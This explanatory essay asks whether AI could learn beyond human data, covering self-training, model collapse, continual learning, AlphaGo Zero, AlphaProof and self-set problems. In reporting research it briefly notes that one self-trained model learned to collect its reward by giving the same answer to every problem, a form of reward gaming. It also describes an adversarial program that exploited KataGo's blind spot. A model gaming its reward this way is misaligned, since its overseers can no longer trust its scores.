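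Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark guessed in *Import AI 469* that machines would match people on these games by mid-2027. His guess may have been too cautious. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort with only a basic harness. It won all 21 with the paper's own harness, which has the model write its theory of the game as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and revise it when a prediction fails. Results on the private games could still differ, though Gemini did about equally well on both sets.

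People had to learn to test a theory against all the evidence. Schema, a modest piece of software outside the model, makes a model do this more reliably. In a trial on ten of the hardest ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 per cent with the full Schema harness and 58.8 per cent when it had to keep its theory in ordinary prose. Neither version changes the model's weights, so this isn't continual learning.

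### Copying the inheritance or learning it again

Engineers have already copied one small part of what evolution built. Cells in the visual cortex respond to simple features in small patches of the scene, and similar cells cover the whole scene. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed an artificial network on the same plan. Convolutional networks, which developed from his design, apply one set of feature detectors across an entire image. This builds in the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the image. Building it in takes a few lines of code and greatly reduces the number of training examples the network needs.

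A machine can also learn the same thing without this built-in structure, but it needs more data. In 2020 researchers at Google trained image-recognising transformers with very little of it. These did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images but better when trained on 300 million, so in this case a large amount of data could replace the built-in structure.

Some parts of the human inheritance may be harder to replace. But an innate prior is information, and the part in DNA is finite, digital and small, so it is a secret that could be learned rather than magic. A complete human genome was published in 2022, and anyone can download it onto a memory stick. Biologists can't yet work out the brain's learning procedure from it, because the genome works only when a living cell interprets it.

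Today's language models mostly get around this by training on human writing. The people who wrote it expect objects to be solid, and the models pick up that expectation from the text. This is a good way to acquire a prior, but it is learning from culture. A machine in the stricter sealed room, with no human writing, would need to get its prior from its designers or from an artificial version of evolution, and nobody yet knows how to write a prior as good as a baby's.

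## Judging new ideas and keeping them

A learner with a good prior has sensible expectations, but to go beyond its teachers it must also decide which of its own new ideas to believe. Some people think present AI judges its ideas too poorly, or can't retain the results, but that a different kind of machine might manage it. The missing ability would then be a secret sauce, which some machine might have, rather than a magic one. Steven Byrnes has described this ability in the most detail, and researchers can now test parts of his claim.

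### Three ingredients

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that open-ended progress needs generation, selection and accumulation. Evolution generates mutations, the better ones survive, and later mutations build on them. Scientists propose ideas, reject most of them, and teach the rest to students, who build on them.

Language models generate many ideas. The AI researcher Quintin Pope saw this as a reason not to expect a sudden leap in AI like the one our ancestors made, because that leap came from sharing ideas far faster than other animals do, and language models can already share ideas. Byrnes replies that sharing isn't enough. A model that only generates ideas is useful as long as a person filters out the nonsense. Otherwise the nonsense spreads, as misleading AI-made pictures have through image searches.

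Selection also has to have a lasting effect. Someone who realises that a belief makes no sense stops holding it, and a healthy scientific field drops refuted ideas from its next textbooks. A chatbot may correct a mistake halfway through an answer, but if its weights are frozen, it is just as likely to make the same mistake in a later conversation.

A learner can select ideas by an external check or by discernment. Evolution has only the external check. Byrnes gives mathematics as an example of discernment working without one, since people built it up for more than two thousand years before any software could check a proof. Most research uses both. He compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because someone has to decide which experiment is worth running and what its result means. Some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others,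 which is decent evidence that these decisions matter.

Even mathematics depends partly on judgment. Anyone can test a conjecture about whole numbers on a few thousand of them, and a patient reader can check a proof line by line, but neither method shows which true statements are worth proving. Mathematicians who rely on judgment also make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found an error in it in 1890. In the early twentieth century, a brilliant school of Italian geometers relied so heavily on intuition that they accepted some false theorems, and their successors had to rebuild the foundations of the field.

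Alexander Grothendieck, who did much of the rebuilding, thought himself clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas quickly. Byrnes cites him to argue that discernment is different from quickness. If so, a model's high score on hard problems with known answers is weak evidence about its discernment.

Byrnes also imagines a cynic who argues that fields without an external check, such as moral philosophy and macroeconomics, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He finds some truth in this but thinks it is overstated. To the extent that the cynic is right, a machine would need less discernment to match people.

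### What a learner can get from its own outputs

In a passage Byrnes quotes, Pope says a system can learn without a teacher only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. This is often true. For example, checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes a minute, but finding those factors given only 8,051 takes longer. A system with this advantage can produce many attempts, score them and train on the best.

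Without the scoring, it would gain nothing. Training on a text x nudges the weights θ in the direction that makes x more probable, which is the gradient of log p(x). If the texts come from the model itself, the average nudge is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_x p_\theta(x)=\nabla_\theta\, 1=0$$

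Training a model on a text makes that text more likely and others less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one. If the model generated the texts itself, these changes cancel out on average, because it already produces each text in proportion to its probability.

This assumes that the model samples texts at its own probabilities. Developers often use a lower "temperature", which favours likely words. At a temperature of one half, the model squares its probabilities and rescales them, so a 60–40 preference between two answers becomes 69–31. If it then trains on the results and repeats the process, the split becomes 84–16 and then 96–4, so the model grows more certain without learning anything new.

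Now add a judge that accepts text x with probability a(x). A model that retrains on what passes will produce

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{a(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_y a(y)\,p(y)}$$

Only a(x) distinguishes this from the old model, so any improvement has to come from the judge.

### An illustration: a judge with a blind spot

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers are right, 10 per cent are errors that its judge always accepts, and 70 per cent are other errors. The judge passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the other errors. After each round, the model retrains on the answers that passed and then reproduces them in the same proportions.

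In the first round, the judge passes 35 of every 100 answers: 18 right answers, 10 accepted errors and 7 other errors. The new model is therefore right 18/35 of the time, or about 51 per cent. The last row of the table shows a different judge, which passes the same number of the original errors (17 out of 80) but has no blind spot, so every error is equally likely to pass.

| Percentage of answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
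|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 51 | 60 | 59 | 57 |
| Errors the judge always accepts | 10 | 29 | 37 | 41 | 43 |
| Other errors | 70 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, if the judge has no blind spot | 20 | 51 | 82 | 95 | 99 |

After one round, the two judges' results are indistinguishable. The careless judge then does very well, because its mistakes don't favour any particular error. The judge with a blind spot soon removes every error it can detect. From then on, it slightly favours the errors it can't detect, because it passes all of them but only nine-tenths of the right answers. By round 20, its model is right less than 20 per cent of the time, worse than at the start, and the judge accepts nearly everything the model produces.

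The judge in the table never changes, but Byrnes thinks the most important thing about human discernment is that it improves. People who spend years on mathematics get better at recognising which ideas are plausible, even if nobody gives them the answers. If the judge learned after round 2 to reject half of the errors it used to miss, the share of right answers would rise to 74 per cent in round 3 and 84 per cent in round 4.

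### Judges in real experiments

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved something similar for linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight-line relationship to data. Their model generates data, a judge discards whatever looks inconsistent with its own beliefs, and the model refits itself to the rest. If θ̂ₖ is the model's estimate after k rounds and θ_c is the centre of the judge's beliefs, then

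$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2\;\le\;\rho^{2k}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{sampling noise},\qquad 0<\rho<1$$

The first term shrinks every round, and the noise disappears if the rounds keep getting larger. So the model's beliefs converge to the judge's, which match the truth only if the judge is unbiased. A slightly biased judge improves the model for a while, but then its bias limits further improvement.

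They also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its own output that a judge model rated most realistic. With the best judge, the generator's error on a standard measure fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But that judge had been trained on the same 60,000 images, so the generator was partly learning from them indirectly. With weaker judges, its progress stopped early or reversed.

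A sealed machine would have to judge its own ideas. In April 2025 Yuxin Zuo and colleagues had a language model answer each mathematics problem many times, and rewarded the answers that matched its most common one. This more than doubled the model's score on a hard competition, although the training included no correct solutions. The next month Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues trained a model for longer with a similar method. The early gains roughly matched those from training on the correct answers, but performance then collapsed because the model had learned to earn the reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

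Even the early gains may not have been new knowledge. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a model from the same family with random rewards, and its score on a set of mathematics problems rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. The random rewards seem to have worked because a detail of the training procedure favoured outputs the model was already likely to produce, much as a low sampling temperature does. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

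Models have also often done poorly at correcting their own text. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* cites findings that such revisions stop helping after a few rounds, and that models often fail to fix an error even when told where it is. Results like these go out of date quickly, though, and a model that fails at this without practice may learn to do it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to teach this skill. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, it trained one model to find faults in proofs written in ordinary prose and another to write proofs that would survive the criticism. The critic first learned from proofs graded by human experts. As the proofs got harder, DeepSeek had the critic examine each one many times and used the combined verdicts as new training data. In the later rounds, these verdicts replaced the human grades. With a lot of computing time,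 the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. It used no proof-checking software, so machines can select mathematical ideas to some degree without it. But the critic's standards came from people at first, and it judged whether proofs were correct, not whether the theorems were worth proving.

### Model collapse

Self-training can also make models worse. The best-known demonstration is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later generations did worse on real text, and by the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits.

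The harm is consistent with the calculation that unselected self-training changes nothing, because that calculation averages over all possible outputs, while a real sample is finite. If one text in a thousand contains some unusual idea, a sample of a thousand texts will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample may never produce it again. Nothing restores the lost ideas afterwards, so the losses accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues also generated their text by a method that searches for likely continuations, which would reduce variety even without these chance losses. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

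Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous stories, the error on test stories grew. When they added the output to everything collected so far, the error stayed level or fell. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" data here means only the data they started with.)

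A linear model shows why. Suppose that fitting the first model introduces an error of size e. If new data replace the old, every round adds another e, so after 20 rounds the error is 20e. If the data accumulate, the noise from round i goes into a pool i times as large, and its contribution to the squared error falls to 1/i²:

$$e\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e\approx1.64\,e$$

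The error never reaches twice its original size, however many rounds there are. Accumulation worked less well in an experiment with pictures of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses began to disappear.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, while another took it as evidence that collapse is avoidable. *Position* concludes that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data, but it treats the loss of rare data as a serious concern. That loss matters for a machine meant to make discoveries, because a new idea is rare when it first appears.

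*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies groups of models that learn from one another. It reports that a model can safely train on only another model's output if every model it learns from, directly or indirectly, is anchored to a stable source. The model collapses if errors can reach it from one with no such anchor. A sealed language model could use the human writing it started with as its anchor, while a network that started with random weights would have to use its own observations of the world.

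Material can even improve as it passes from one generation of learners to the next. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simplified networks in which each generation learns from data the last one produced, and the data settle into a regular structure instead of degrading. Something like this may have happened when younger signers in Nicaragua reorganised what they learned from older pupils. But this process selects whatever is easy to learn, which suits a grammar but is not enough for a theory of heat, because an easily learned theory can be wrong.

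### Whether the weights have to change

A learner also has to keep the ideas it selects. Byrnes thinks this requires changing the weights, and he illustrates the point with a thought experiment about a model that is given linear algebra only in its context window. Context alone may not be enough because each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have computed, for the current word and the earlier ones. The model can therefore run out of layers before it reaches the end of a long chain of new ideas.

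The commenter who defended written notes pointed out that notes get round this limit, because each word that comes out of the top layer goes back in at the bottom. This is right in principle. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer writing enough intermediate steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Byrnes accepts that a language model could imitate any computer this way, without understanding what the computer was doing. But he claims that no text, whether a textbook or the model's own notes, could explain eigenvectors to a model new to the subject in one pass through its layers. The commenter thought such a text might exist for a near-future model.

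The commenter also argued that stored activations can serve the same purpose as weights. As a transformer processes text, it saves the intermediate results for each word and looks them up later. When it processes the next word, the saved results and the weights are both just numbers that affect the output, so a model might work out what a matrix is, save that and build on it. Byrnes answered that the calculation for each new word still has to start at the first layer, and another participant added that the results saved at low layers contain little understanding. The commenter replied that after a good written explanation, even the low layers could save a useful summary of it.

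One experiment comes close to testing this. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues then found that nearly all of the benefit in such tests came from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. That is what Byrnes would expect, though those models are now old. GPT-6 Astra provides mild evidence against his view, because it invented a shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games and used it without any change to its weights. But it was drawing on algebra it already knew, and none of the games is as deep as linear algebra.

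Byrnes also asks us to suppose that a transformer watches a second program learn the video game Breakout, from random flailing to skilled play. With its weights frozen, the transformer might then imitate the program's early or skilled play, but he doubts that it would keep improving past anything it had seen. The second program improves because millions of updates change its weights, and he thinks the only practical way to find out where those updates lead is to make them. Some researchers claim to have trained transformers that learn this way without weight updates. Byrnes complains that the papers he read never show the transformer outplaying the program it watched, and a commenter who had offered one as a counterexample admitted misreading a graph.

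Another reply is that human knowledge grew because each generation taught the next, without any one brain having to learn forever. Similarly, a million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, and the developers could train the next model on all of it. Byrnes says this amounts to a model retraining itself, so he would count it as continual learning, but he doesn't expect it to get far without outside help. He thinks it might work a little at first, especially if the model trained on its finished work and not on its rough reasoning. He expects that it would then lock in mistakes it couldn't detect, become confident about them and use them to make more. That is a reasonable fear about a system with no outside feedback, but a system that can run experiments could use the results to find some of its mistakes.

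### Writing new knowledge into the weights

Engineers can change a model's weights at any time, but new learning tends to damage what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. When they let all the weights change, its score fell by 89 per cent. When they changed only the few entries in a large built-in memory that were most relevant to the new facts, the model learned just as much and its score fell by 11 per cent.

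Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, updates a model with less computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small correction. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has nearly 17 million entries. The correction is the product of two thin grids, perhaps 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have only about 65,000 entries. Each correction normally needs its own training run. Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network to turn a document into a correction in a single pass. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context window. In one test, it reliably recalled a fact hidden in a text more than four times as long as its context window.

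A reader suggested Doc-to-LoRA to Byrnes as progress on continual learning. He thought it was clever but fell short of what he means by the term, which is broader. A more specific reason for doubt is that the second network learns to make the model answer as it would with the document in its context window. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its window, it still won't understand the material after the correction.

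SEAL, which researchers at MIT published in 2025, lets a model write its own study notes. The model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and trains on what it wrote. When it trained on the passages alone, it answered 33.5 per cent of questions about them correctly without rereading them. After it had also learned by reward which kinds of notes helped most, it answered 47 per cent correctly, slightly more than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. But the reward came from test questions that somebody else supplied, and as the model studied more passages, it forgot the earlier ones.

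In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published a method called self-distillation that reduced the forgetting. They have the model attempt a task without seeing an example of how to do it, then train it to match what it would have done with the example in view. Because the model learns from its own attempts, its weights change less than if it copied the example, and it learned several skills in succession without losing the earlier ones. The method works less well for small models, which benefit little from seeing an example.

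In self-distillation, as in Doc-to-LoRA, the model teaches itself only what it could already understand from its context window. Byrnes thinks that isn't much, but a learner could take a long subject in short steps. A model might understand the first chapter of the textbook from its window, write it into its weights, and then be able to understand the second. One of his readers proposed roughly this. The published tests of these methods involve separate facts and skills, not a long chain of ideas in which each depends on the last. In a chain like that, the model might forget what it had learned, and any misunderstanding of the first chapter would also go into the weights and affect how it read every later chapter.

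## Machines that learn without human examples

Machines that learn without human examples have got furthest in games, where the rules provide a perfect external check. The clearest case is Go, in which two players place stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. The following year Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which never trained on a human game.

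AlphaGo Zero relies on a neural network that starts with random weights. For any position, the network puts out a probability for each possible move and a single number that estimates who will win. At first both are useless. The program improves them by repeating a cycle:

1. Before each move, the program explores what might follow, using the rules of Go to work out the resulting positions. It does this 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and the network evaluates the new positions it reaches.
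2. It plays one of the moves that it explored most, then does the same for the other side. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the proportions in which the search explored the moves, and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
4. It plays more games with the adjusted network.

At each point in the search, the program follows the move *a* with the highest value of

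$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, and P(a) is the probability the network gave the move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N_total is the total for all moves, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 1 and the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1. After 100 explorations, the search has tried the first move 89 times, with an average evaluation of 0.40, and the second 11 times, with an average of 0.50. The first now scores 0.40 + 0.6 × 10/90, or about 0.47, and the second scores 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/12, or about 0.58. So the search explores the second move next, despite the low probability the network gave it, and keeps returning to it as long as its evaluations stay high.

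Training then makes this quantity as small as possible, along with a penalty for large weights:

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

The first term compares the network's estimate, v, with the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities, p, match the proportions from the search, π. If most of the search went to the neglected move, the network will give that move a higher probability next time.

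The search chooses better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. A player who can't tell at a glance whether a move is good may still see that it loses a stone three moves later. Training adjusts the network toward the moves the search found, so the next search starts from better initial guesses. A bad network can mislead the search, but it doesn't affect how the finished game is scored.

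### What it achieved and what people supplied

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

A larger AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11. This is the fairer comparison because Master used the same learning method but started from human games. The match shows that a program could become stronger than Master without human games. It doesn't establish that starting from human games made Master weaker, because Master also had some features that engineers had designed by hand.

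Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict moves in human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

AlphaGo Zero discovered much of what people had worked out about Go over thousands of years, but in a different order. After three hours of training, it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer some previously unknown variations. It was slow to understand ladders, long chains of captures that people learn about almost at once.

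The team listed the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero started with: the rules, a precise way of scoring finished games, a network laid out to match the board's grid, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. Engineers also supplied the search method and borrowed the network's design from image recognition. None of this is an example of how to play, so AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch.

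AlphaZero did not use the rotations and reflections, which don't apply to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with almost the same settings for each. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that it had learned which positions were worth examining.

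The four-hour figure is a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at once. One chip would have needed more than two years. Some chess players complained that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, but in a longer match, whose results DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero reached a similar level without using the rules in its search, because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves. An ordinary program still had to run the games and report the winner.

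Even a perfect check can leave a learner with blind spots. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe. An amateur learned the trick and used it against strong programs too. KataGo had learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself, so its usual opponent had the same blind spot.

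### Proofs instead of games

Mathematics has no final score, but software can check a proof. Lean is a proof checker in which the user states a theorem and then enters commands, called tactics, that change what remains to be proved. To prove that for every n there is a larger prime number, the user might start with a tactic that introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The user then has to show that p is larger than n, which is true because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. Finally, a small, trusted part of Lean checks the whole proof.

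Byrnes points out in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that a proof checker such as Lean gives a program what the checkmate detector gave AlphaZero. DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean in this way. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that proposes tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a search that tests the tactics in Lean. The system loses one point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. The network then trains on the attempts that Lean has verified.

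AlphaProof didn't start with random weights, though. The team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It also needed problems to practise on, because mathematics has no single starting position like the empty board in Go. The team had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean, often in several ways, which produced some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

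For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. The researchers tested it on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, and from the Putnam competition. They left out Olympiad geometry, which Lean's library didn't cover well. The computing time below is the average per problem for a single chip.

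| Computing time per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof needed two or three days for each solution, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

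AlphaProof went far beyond the proofs it had imitated, but its concepts came from a library that people had written. Hubert and colleagues say research mathematics will also require theory building, which means adding new concepts to that library. They call it an open question how to give a machine any sense of which mathematics is interesting.

### Problems that a machine sets itself

A learner that invented its own problems would need less from people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both write problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. The system then runs the code in Python to check the answer.

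The model also earns a reward for the problems it writes. If it solves one in a fraction r of its attempts, the reward is

$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } r=0 \text{ or } r=1\\ 1-r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model earns no reward for writing a problem that is impossible or that it always solves. It earns 0.5 for a problem it solves half the time, and 0.875 for one it solves once in eight attempts. This pushes the model to write problems near the limit of its ability, which have to get harder as it improves.

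After this training, a model with seven billion weights scored an average of 1.8 points higher across tests of coding and mathematics than similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code.

Zhao and colleagues' term "zero data" refers only to the last stage of training. The model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code, and the results depended on how capable it was before the last stage. In one series of models, the gain was 5.7 points with three billion weights, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

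The same procedure would be very hard to run from random weights. Two Go players making random moves still finish the game, and one of them wins, so even the first game contains some information. A language model with random weights produces gibberish. If it chooses from 150,000 tokens, it will produce any particular ten-token program about once in 10⁵² attempts. Many other programs would work just as well, but nearly everything the model wrote would fail to run, so it would earn no reward and have nothing to learn from.

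Researchers can make it easier for a system to learn from a random start. In 2024 Gabriel Poesia and colleagues gave a transformer with random weights only a proof checker and the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory. Their software let the model write only well-formed statements, so even its random output contained things to prove. The model learned to propose and prove harder statements, and got better at proving textbook theorems it had never seen. These theorems were elementary, and people had chosen the axioms. Still, the model learned some mathematics from scratch, whereas AlphaProof and Absolute Zero started from human text.

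Later systems that set their own problems have mostly still started from a trained language model. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in August 2025, does not use Python. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, another answers each one many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The method improved the models at first, but by the third round the share of those answers that were actually correct had fallen from 79 to 63 per cent. In December 2025, researchers at Meta had a model insert bugs into real software and learn to repair them. Tests on the repaired code again provided a reliable check, but people had written the software.

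### Signals and skills passed between agents

Researchers have also tried to reproduce small parts of human culture with artificial agents, programs that act in a simulated world to earn rewards.

In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues showed two agents a pair of photographs. One agent knew which one was the target and could send the other agent a single symbol. Both earned a reward if the second agent picked the right picture. The symbols meant nothing at first, but after practice the agents succeeded almost every time. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni later found that agents trained in a similar game could also succeed with pictures of random noise, so their symbols may have described patches of light and dark rather than the things in the photographs.

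Agents don't automatically invent anything like grammar, either. Satwik Kottur and colleagues had agents exchange symbols about 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. When the agents had plenty of symbols, they did well on the objects they had practised with but got only about a quarter of new ones right. They got roughly three-quarters of new ones right after the researchers limited the answering agent to four symbols and made it forget each exchange, which forced it to reuse the same symbols in different combinations. The useful structure therefore came from limits the researchers imposed, though human memory also has limits.

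Replacing the learners can have a similar effect. Fushan Li and Michael Bowling repeatedly replaced the listening agent with an untrained one, and the signals became more regular and easier to learn.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied whether skills could build up in this way. Their agents had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals in the right order on a small, partly visible grid, or find a short route between cities. In the main experiment, each generation started with random weights and trained alongside the best agent of the previous generation. The new agents saw the older one less and less often, and not at all by the end. They got no reward for copying it, so they imitated it only when that helped with the task.

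On the digit task, agents with one earlier generation to learn from did better than an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. On the route task, it took two generations to beat a lone agent with five generations' worth of training. This is partly because the lone agents settled into early habits and stopped improving, while a new generation starts without its predecessors' bad habits. Periodically resetting part of the lone agents' networks also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best.

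In another version, the weights stayed fixed during the test and agents passed on only what they had found out about a particular puzzle. Cook and colleagues first trained these agents alongside an expert program that could see the whole puzzle but sometimes made mistakes. If the expert was too accurate, the agents relied on it and explored too little, so later generations made less progress. If it was too unreliable, the agents never learned to use what others knew.

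These agents did not have to work out whom to learn from, which is one of the hardest problems in cultural evolution. Henrich's model of culture assumes that learners can tell who is most skilled, but in these experiments the researchers' software picked the agent with the highest score. The sequences and routes were also fixed puzzles, which limited what any number of generations could learn.

Later work has used language models, which can pass on advice in words. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 copies of a model play a game in which players could give each other resources, and the recipient got double the amount given. The more successful half survived into the next generation, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while groups of GPT-4o did not. But both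 models had already learned a great deal about human cooperation, so the groups weren't developing a culture from scratch.

### The era of experience

The systems described so far needed different things from people.

| System | Starting weights | Source of verdicts | Source of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Random | Rules of the game | A game that people chose |
| Poesia and colleagues' prover | Random | Proof checker | Its own, from axioms that people wrote |
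| AlphaProof | Trained on human text and proofs | Lean | Mostly translations of human problems |
| Absolute Zero | Trained on human text | Python | Its own |
| Cook and colleagues' agents | Random | Scores built into the task | Puzzles that people designed |

People have removed human examples from training in some cases and human-set tasks in others, but they have always supplied the judgments of whether the system had succeeded. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that feedback from the world can replace those judgments. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward.

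Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never made the leap from simulated problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of real life. Language models can attempt a far wider range of tasks, but with the shift to them, AI lost some of its ability to discover knowledge for itself. If people judge an AI system's ideas before anyone tries them, the system can't learn strategies that those people fail to appreciate. A system that had learned only from what people wrote 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and it would have to make predictions and run experiments to correct this. Silver and Sutton therefore want AI systems to act over months or years and learn from the measured consequences, such as crop yields, profits, energy use or the strength of a new material.

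The usual objection is that most fields have no easy and reliable way to check results. Byrnes's examples include law, military strategy and running a business. A company's profit or loss may take years to appear, and may be due to luck or a competitor's mistake. The level of carbon dioxide in the air, one of the rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest, is an even worse check. There is only one atmosphere, and billions of people affect it, so it would be very hard to isolate the effect of a system's own actions.

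Measurements can also mislead. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant might learn from signals such as its user's resting heart rate, but some heart drugs lower that rate without making anyone fitter. They propose letting users choose the goal and report how satisfied they are, so that the system learns how to combine the signals. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain how this would work, for example which observation should count when two conflict. Settling such conflicts takes discernment, as it does when an experiment contradicts a theory.

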